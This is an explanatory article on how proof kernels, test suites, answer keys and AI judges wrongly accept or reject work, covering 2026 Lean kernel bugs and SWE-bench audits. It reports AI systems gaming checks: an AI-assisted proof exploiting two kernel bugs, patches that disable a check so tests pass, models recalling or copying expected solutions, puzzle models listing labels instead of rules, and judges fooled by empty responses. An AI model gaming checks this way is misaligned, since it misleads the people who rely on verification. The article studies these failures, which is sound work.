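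1. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a convenient language, with commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases".
2. A large program called the elaborator expands this into one complete expression, the proof term.
3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term from Lean's basic rules, and accepts the proof only if that type matches the theorem's statement.

A bug in the elaborator or a mistake by the person or the AI may produce a faulty proof term, which the kernel then rejects. As long as the kernel is correct, errors anywhere else can cause false rejections but not false acceptances.

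Isabelle and HOL Light, two older proof assistants, get the same protection without storing proof terms. They follow a design by Robin Milner in which a theorem is a kind of data that only the kernel's code can create, by applying a rule of logic to existing theorems.

Designers put soundness first because one false acceptance can make everything else the kernel accepts untrustworthy. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and by the ordinary rules of logic every other statement follows from it. A kernel that accepts one proof of False can therefore be made to accept anything. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that build on one another, so others could also come to depend on a false theorem before anyone noticed. After a false rejection, somebody usually has to spend an afternoon rewriting the proof.

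Ideally, a kernel should also be complete, but Lean's can't be fully complete. A proof term leaves out routine computation, which the kernel must do itself. To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel computes the left side and checks that it agrees with the right. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that no program can always decide whether two expressions agree in this sense under Lean's rules. A sound kernel that always finishes must therefore reject some valid proofs, though mathematicians rarely run into them.

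### The kernel bugs of 2026

*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to verify the kernel of Lean 4. It says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during that version's entire release history. Lean 4 added features that changed the underlying theory, so Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's rules are sound no longer applied directly. *Lean4Lean* treats mistakes in both the theory and the code as expected, and AI systems turned out to be good at finding them.

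In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had an AI system search for proofs of False in Lean and in Rocq, another proof assistant. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool the release notes recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

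Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked in it, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++.

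A week later, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), in which he traces the false acceptance to two unrelated bugs.

The bug in Lean's kernel involved nested types, such as a tree defined as a label together with a list of smaller trees. To handle the list, the kernel makes its own copy of the list type, specialised to trees, and checks the copy. But some types take a parameter that does not appear in their contents. The copy of such a type omitted the parameter, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Someone could put a meaningless expression in that position and use it to derive False. The elaborator would have caught the expression, but a program can skip the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel.

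Nanoda did check that position, but it had a bug in which it didn't check that an expression taking one field out of a record named the right type of record. The "disproof" filled the position that Lean's kernel skipped with an expression that the old version of nanoda accepted.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before, so anyone using its current version would have been safe. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

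Either way, the episode weakens the case for multiplying error rates across independent checkers. Two kernels written by different people in different languages may well have unrelated bugs, and both are then very unlikely to accept the same honest mistake in a proof. But a producer that searches for something both kernels accept needs only one expression that exploits a bug in each.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed that an invalid proof can also look checked without any fault in the kernel. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The company, again with the help of GPT-5.6, traced the problem to a function that extracts parts of text strings. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 was affected. Anyone who trusts the checkmarks is relying on all the software that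 produces them, not just the kernel.

### Do large kernels and second checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on Isabelle for decades, blamed Lean's design. His main complaint in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is that Lean's kernel has too much in it. Isabelle and the HOL family start from a few principles and construct everything else from them, including recursive functions and data types like the tree above. The construction is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build rules for such things into their kernels, and several of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from those rules.

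Paulson also thinks that second checkers are a waste. They need stored proof terms, which take up a great deal of memory, and Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. It's like towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and finding that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson's recommendation for people who care most about soundness is HOL Light or HOL4, or better still Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. (Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson readily admits.)

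Two days later, de Moura defended second checkers, without mentioning Paulson. He argued that the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs, which makes such a proof harder to produce than if one bug were enough, as long as people keep both programs up to date. There was also new evidence for second checkers, since nanoda caught all the further programming mistakes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found by searching Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity.

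That answers Paulson's point about second checkers fairly well. Somebody found these bugs by looking for them, and they had not put any false theorem into circulation. But a second checker that blocks every one of a batch of newly found bugs is clearly useful. The "spare car" failed once, on a proof that triggered its particular fault.

De Moura also rejected a proposal to stop users from sending definitions directly to the kernel. Restricting the elaborator would leave other ways to cheat, such as writing Lean's compiled files by hand or tampering with its memory. If the proof term is stored, the kernel can check it in a separate process, where the program that produced it can't interfere.

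Paulson's case against large kernels holds up better. The July bug was in the code for nested types, which *Lean4Lean* lists among the features that changed the theory between Lean 3 and Lean 4. De Moura correctly describes it as a bug in the implementation, not in the theory, but a kernel with more rules has more code where such bugs can occur. Lean 3's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had today's AI systems to search its kernel for bugs. Lean's developers seem to accept part of Paulson's argument, since one of them is now working on simpler kernels.

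### A kernel with a consistency proof

Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, came with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that con-leche is consistent in the sense that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type can be read as a set, and each expression as a member of the set for its type, so that all of Lean's rules hold. False corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

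The theorem covers the algorithm that con-leche uses, including the handling of nested types where the July bug was. It rules out a whole class of programming mistakes, but it depends on several things that could still go wrong:

- The set theory has to be consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. *Lean4Lean* says that Carneiro's original model, which con-leche's proof follows, used standard set theory plus some very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals.
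- Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a soundness bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through.
- The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could have bugs, and so could the software it runs on, such as the library for arithmetic with large numbers.

Breitner addressed the last problem with a second kernel, con-ron, which is an AI system's translation of con-leche into Rust. Breitner used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The two kernels run on different compilers and different supporting software, which are very unlikely to share a bug. This argument for independence is better than the usual one because the remaining sources of error are separate pieces of software.

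Lean4lean, a third kernel, has its own verification project, which is still unfinished. Carneiro modelled the kernel on the official one, so it had the July bug too. The consistency proof didn't yet cover the part with the bug. De Moura says that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug, which is plausible because no correct proof of consistency could have been completed while the bug remained.

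Con-leche's theorem covers only soundness. A kernel that rejected every proof would also satisfy it, because an empty collection has a model. Finding out whether con-leche accepts the proofs it should requires testing or another theorem.

### Scoring soundness and completeness separately

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs Lean kernels on a common set of tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers. The tests included 97 bad proofs that a kernel should reject, 150 good ones it should accept, and some corner cases that don't count towards the score. A checker can also decline a test, and the Arena treats a crash or a timeout as declining.

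The Arena's page *Checker "always-decline"* describes several of the bad proofs, which are small and designed to trick a kernel. One puts a proof of True into a package that is supposed to hold a proof of False, then takes it out as a proof of False. A kernel that doesn't check what went into the package will accept this. Another test defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for step-by-step calculation. An old version of nanoda accepted it because it compared the file's rule with itself instead of with a rule it had worked out independently, so any rule would have passed.

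The good proofs range from one-line definitions to the whole of Mathlib, which is a 5.9-gigabyte file.

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many bad proofs they accepted. It breaks ties by how many good proofs they rejected, then by how fast they checked Mathlib (with those that couldn't check it placed last), and finally by how many tests they declined. Some of the results were:

| Rank | Checker | Bad proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Good proofs: accepted / rejected / declined |
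|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nano-lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| 13 | con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| 17 | Lean's official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| 23 | evmlean | 86 / 0 / 11 | 106 / 0 / 44 |
| 25 | overfull | 80 / 0 / 17 | 100 / 0 / 50 |
| 26 | lean4lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 |

Eleven checkers, including the official kernel, got every test right and were ranked by speed. The bottom nine each accepted at least one bad proof. One of these, rpylean, accepted 148 of the 150 good proofs and was among the fastest on Mathlib, but it ranked 33rd because it also accepted four bad ones.

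The Arena has also run two trivial checkers as baselines, one that rejects everything and one that declines everything. In March 2026, when the test suite was smaller, *Checker "always-reject"* recorded a soundness score of 42 out of 42 and a completeness score of 0 out of 94. Neither baseline is in the November ranking. The checker that rejects everything would place 28th, ahead of all nine kernels that accepted a bad proof. The one that declines everything would place higher, just ahead of lean4lean, because it never gives a wrong verdict.

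The lean4lean kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes of computing time and rejected every bad proof. It ranks 26th because it also wrongly rejected seven valid ones. *Checker "lean4lean"* lists them. One, a test called navier-stokes-euler, appears to be OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow. Anyone who relied on lean4lean alone would have concluded that this proof was faulty.

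Evmlean, three places higher, runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. According to *Checker "evmlean"*, it declines anything that exceeds its computing budget, including Mathlib and every other large library in the suite. Overfull, one place above lean4lean, is written in the typesetting language TeX and declined a third of the good proofs.

Under this ranking, a false acceptance counts as infinitely worse than a false rejection, and declining counts as almost harmless. That's sensible for somebody who has plenty of kernels to choose from, because another kernel can take over if one declines, whereas a wrong rejection may send people looking for a mistake that isn't there. If only one kernel were available, lean4lean would be far more useful than overfull.

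The scores also aren't estimates of α and β. People wrote many of the bad proofs to reproduce bugs they had already found, including the one from July. Developers see the tests and fix whatever fails. The suite grew from 42 bad proofs in March to 97 in November because people kept finding new ways to fool kernels.

Con-leche accepted no bad proofs and rejected no good ones, but it declined to rule on six good proofs. One was a large formalisation of Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Two others were tiny files, unusual only in the order of their entry numbers. The consistency proof has no bearing on these refusals.

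Members of the MetaRocq project wrote down the rules of Rocq's core language, wrote a type checker for it, and proved that the checker is sound (it accepts only what the rules allow) and complete (it accepts everything they allow). The proof assumes that the rules are well behaved, in particular that every computation they permit terminates, and it does not cover some of Rocq's features, such as its module system.

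Con-leche's theorem connects the kernel's verdicts to set theory, so it would expose a contradiction in the rules as well as a bug in the code, but it allows any number of false rejections. MetaRocq's theorem rules out false rejections but assumes the rules are sound. Because of Carneiro's result about comparing expressions, nobody can prove an exact equivalent of MetaRocq's theorem for a Lean kernel that always reaches a verdict. It might still be possible to prove that con-leche accepts some large, well-defined class of valid proofs.

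### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

Everything so far concerns whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Whether that statement means what its author intended is a separate matter, which the kernel cannot check.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose you write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

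This slip is harmless, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of the resulting false statement. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody mistakenly added the condition n ≤ 2 to the theorem's condition n > 2, no number would satisfy both, and the statement would be true only because it covers no numbers. A kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof. If that proof were titled "Fermat's Last Theorem", it could easily mislead someone who read only the title and the verdict.

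*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a less obvious example. An author defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. If an AI system translates the definition with that function, m becomes 0 without an error, and Lean will accept algebra about m even though the original definition doesn't define a number.

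Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can detect this problem for every such definition. Like the other impossibility results, this is about the worst case, and a mathematician would notice the problem with x + y − n = 0 in a few seconds.

Formal statements that don't match a paper's claims are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in around 38 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the conjecture.

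OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were finished. The code is still valuable. OpenAI's authors have retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. But a paper can come with Lean code even if Lean hasn't checked its main theorem, so a reader has to open the file to find out whether it has.

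Opening the file sometimes isn't enough to check a statement, because the statement depends on the definitions of all the words in it, and Mathlib lacks many of the definitions used in current research. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

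In Buzzard's view, the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a reasonable argument that the definitions avoid some mistakes. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if the definitions left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that was too broad could put extra groups on the list, and the theorem would still be provable but weaker than intended.

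In 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean had accepted all of the code, but several Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues found problems with the statements. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were formalised. Jack McCarthy went through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry material, the AI had succeeded with exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta did check whether the statements were faithful to the books, but it mostly left that job to other AI systems.

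The misreadings in these cases concern the statement of a theorem. Bastounis and colleagues have a different complaint about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a Lean formalisation alongside a long written proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the headline theorem, but they object to treating it as a check on the written proof.

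A simple example is a school exercise to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra received a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and a request to write the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

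The kernel checks only whether the Lean code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If that argument has a gap, an AI system that keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it has an incentive to use a different one, since that may be the quickest way to get the code accepted.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean code differs from the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, and needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs five more, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a term involving pressure, which they derive by different methods. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't, so neither can easily replace the other.

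They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the discrepancies they found give little reason to think so. The Lean proof reaches the same theorem with the weaker lemma, so the difference between four derivatives and five evidently doesn't matter for the result. But the Lean proof is not evidence for the paper's version of the lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use that version in another proof has to rely on the written argument alone.

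Part of the disagreement is about what OpenAI offered. OpenAI describes the code as containing formalisations of the results in the papers, and a result can be correct even if its published proof is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. Most mathematicians also want to know why, because they hope to reuse the ideas, and for that they need the written proof to be right. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that papers like OpenAI's need the same peer review as any other, even if they come with Lean code.

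## Test suites and answer keys

Programmers rarely prove formally that a program works. They usually run it on a selection of inputs and compare each result with the one they expect. Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. An ideal test suite is therefore complete but unsound. A correct program passes every test, so any failure proves a fault, but a wrong program may pass too.

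Suppose someone has to write a function that recognises leap years, and submits this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function returns True whenever the year is divisible by 4. Its test suite has three tests, which expect True for 2024, False for 2023 and True for 2000. The function passes all three, but it wrongly returns True for 1900, which wasn't a leap year because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

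Dijkstra's limit doesn't apply if testers can try every input. Someone who only needs a leap-year function to work for the years 1 to 9999 can test them all in under a second, given a reliable list of leap years to compare with. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion tests a second.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose the function must raise an error for years below 1, and a test checks that the error message is exactly "year must be positive". A correct function with the message "year must be 1 or later" fails. Real suites often have both gaps and arbitrary requirements like this one, so they accept some incorrect programs and reject some correct ones.

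A test oracle is whatever decides if a test's result is acceptable. It can be a line in the test, a reference program or a person. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) apply the usual ideas of soundness and completeness to one test at a time. They call an oracle complete if it passes the program on every test where the program behaves as specified, and sound if the program behaves as specified on every test that the oracle passes.

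In the leap-year example, the oracle is sound and complete on all three tests because the expected answers are correct. The suite is still unsound because no test covers 1900. A suite can also be unsound because its oracle is too lenient, such as one that only checks that the function doesn't crash. But a suite is incomplete only if its oracle rejects a correct result on some test.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that adding tests to a suite can only shrink the set of programs it accepts. Whether the newly rejected programs are wrong depends on the oracle.

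### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023, EvalPlus made an early measurement for AI-written code by giving HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' scores by up to 19–29%, and 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions had errors. Stroebl and colleagues used these extended tests as their standard of correctness. However, extended tests can be too strict. On MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended ones rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

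Most recent work concerns SWE-bench, whose tasks come from projects on GitHub. An AI agent gets an issue description and the project's code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. The benchmark runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for the human fix. Some should fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that nothing else broke. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of 93 developers.

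In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on both the human fix and the AI patches, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In one, a function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only data missing from both, so it accepted a patch that crashed when data was missing from x alone.

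They also found faults in the program that reads the test logs. For one task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Together, the new tests and the repaired log reader exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite. This lowered the top agent's score on Verified only slightly, from 55.0% to 53.6%.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model try to write tests that would give different results on the AI patch and the human fix, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches.

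A patch that differs from the human fix isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and four right, but couldn't decide on the other 51, often because the issue didn't specify what should happen. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that sometimes reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The AI's patch turned off the check in those situations, which stopped the false reports but also let actual imaginary coordinates through.

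*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two researchers with UTBoost, found many more errors. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code around each fix that the existing tests didn't reach. It also wrote subtly faulty versions of the human fix that still passed, and then tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents that had previously passed, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

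Some of these rejections are debatable. For example, 25 patches failed a new test because they couldn't handle a database password given as a number instead of text, a case the original test didn't cover. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the researchers found new tests that enforced peculiarities of the human fix, and they corrected or removed those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

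These audits start from accepted patches, so they measure the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, not α. The leading agent's scores allow a rough estimate of α. If the new tests are right about every patch and the original tests never rejected a right one, then 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but accepted by the original tests. Dividing 16.6 by 37.8 gives an α of about 44%.

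A producer that looks for gaps in a test suite can find more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. When a language model wrote tests to close such gaps, the tests were defective and rejected the human fix 61.9% of the time.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) also suggests that AI systems have difficulty writing good test suites. It evaluates AI-written suites on collections of right and wrong patches for the same issue. Wu and colleagues report that with the best setup, the suites failed on the faulty code and passed on the human fix for 59% of tasks, but accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9%. The patches' labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so some are probably wrong.

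Tests also become weaker evidence once the producer has used them to revise its work. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed AI-written tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the AI-written tests, 251 passed them, and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revisions therefore added eight patches that passed both sets and 14 that passed only the AI-written tests.

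### Right programs that fail

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that over-specific tests in the original SWE-bench could reject correct solutions. The developers who selected the 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified were supposed to remove such cases, but many remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the human fix that the issue didn't mention, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't include. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

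For example, one issue was a request for a tool to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import the function `get_annotation`, which the human fix happened to create. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test checks its behaviour. Another task describes one bug in a function for modular arithmetic, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

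The 59.4% is a share of tasks, not of correct patches, so it isn't β. The sample also contains only tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests should be more common. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the answers in training. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it. A checker with many false rejections can therefore reward models for remembering the expected solution instead of for solving the problem.

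OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but audited it within months and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were found to be broken. Engineers reviewed them separately and found 249 broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark.

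Others had also found problems with SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the full set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

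The company Datacurve measured both errors, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of right ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. By the odds rule, passing the tests multiplies the odds that a patch is right by about 9 on SWE-Bench Pro and by about 330 on DeepSWE.

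Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, and the AI judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly approved some patches, Datacurve would have counted SWE-Bench Pro's correct rejections of them as false. But the judge agreed almost completely with DeepSWE's tests, so it probably wasn't very lenient, at least on those tasks.

The way Datacurve made the tests also makes the difference plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DeepSWE as 113 new tasks with hand-written tests that check what the program does, regardless of its internal design. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro reuse tests that developers wrote for one particular fix.

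### What maintainers would merge

Passing tests doesn't mean that a project would accept the code. The AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that they would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

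That estimate is adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' approval rates averaged 24 points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

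The number of false acceptances among these patches depends on what "right" means. The maintainers rejected some patches that didn't fix the issue or that broke other code, and those are false acceptances by almost any standard. They rejected others that were badly written or ignored the project's conventions but may have worked. METR also stresses that the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

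METR found few false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may be due to OpenAI's selection of difficult tasks or to METR's small sample, since one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. METR may also have missed some working patches, because the maintainers rejected a third of merged human patches and presumably rejected some working AI patches too.

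### Matching an answer to a key

For mathematics and science questions, developers often check only the final answer. A rule-based checker extracts it from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a key. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Huang, Zeng and others in which such checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, which is 1 − β, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, so they rejected 7–14% of right answers. On general science questions, recall dropped to between 0.35 and 0.58.

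These checkers reject so many right answers because one answer can take many forms. If the key is 1/2, a model may write 0.5, 3/6, 50% or "one half", and the rules have to cover each of these. A wrong answer passes only if it matches the key after the rules have simplified both, which rarely happens unless the rules are too tolerant. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a small percentage error.

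No set of rules can recognise every pair of equal answers, because, as Daniel Richardson proved in 1968, no program can always decide whether two formulas built from ordinary functions such as sines and exponentials are equal. But most false rejections have simpler causes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical ways. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

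Xu and others audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were right. This is consistent with a β of about 10%, because the 38.5% is a share of rejections and a capable model gives few wrong answers to reject. For example, if β = 10%, α = 0 and the model is right 86% of the time, about 38% of the rejected responses will be right.

The key can be wrong or incomplete. Zhu and Kang collected answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. The checker had rejected these because it failed to recognise an equivalent answer or because the key was incomplete.

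An answer key is also sound only if the final answer is all that matters. A student can make two errors that cancel out and still get the right number. If the standard of correctness is valid reasoning, accepting that response is a false acceptance, and better matching rules won't prevent it.

### AI judges

Developers often replace a checker's rules with a language model, which can recognise that "one half" and 0.5 are the same number without a rule for it. The errors then tend to shift from rejecting correct answers to accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had a false positive rate (α) of 0% and a false negative rate (β) of 10.4%, while an AI judge had α = 33.6% and β = 16.2%.

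The flexibility that lets a judge accept unfamiliar wording probably also makes it easier to mislead. A rule-based checker has nothing to compare if a response contains no answer, but a judge may respond to the tone or layout of the text. Zhao and others tested judges on responses that contained only a symbol or a generic opening phrase, with no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These are old models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Larger judges weren't consistently safer in this study. A model in training can learn to produce such responses if the judge rewards them.

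Some developers combine two checkers leniently, by applying the rules first and asking a judge only about the answers that the rules reject. With the MATH-500 figures, and assuming that the two make independent mistakes on right answers, β would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%. But the rules reject every wrong answer, so the judge would check all of them, and α would rise from zero to 33.6%. If the producer is right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are right would drop from 100% to about 75%. The combination is worthwhile only if the judge has a low α. Xu and others used a small model as the judge, but Gupta and Joshi note that its α is unreported.

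Some AI judges are strict, such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. Models trained specifically to compare answers are more accurate than general ones but still miss valid variants. Some rule-based checkers are also lenient. On one set of logic puzzles, the checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels for the examples, so models could pass by listing the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

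Difficulty also matters, especially for judges that work without an answer key. Zhou and others found that such judges rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. An average β can therefore look acceptable even if the judge rejects about half of the right answers to the hardest problems.

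## Peer review and expert panels

A program that passes its tests will sooner or later meet an input that shows whether it works. Research papers rarely get such a clear test. Often the only way to find out if a paper is right is to ask another expert, and experts are the checkers whose errors are in question. Researchers have found three partial ways around this:

- They plant errors in a paper and count how many reviewers notice. The paper is wrong by construction, so accepting it is a false acceptance.
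- They follow rejected papers for some years. If one turns out to be good, its rejection may have been a false rejection.
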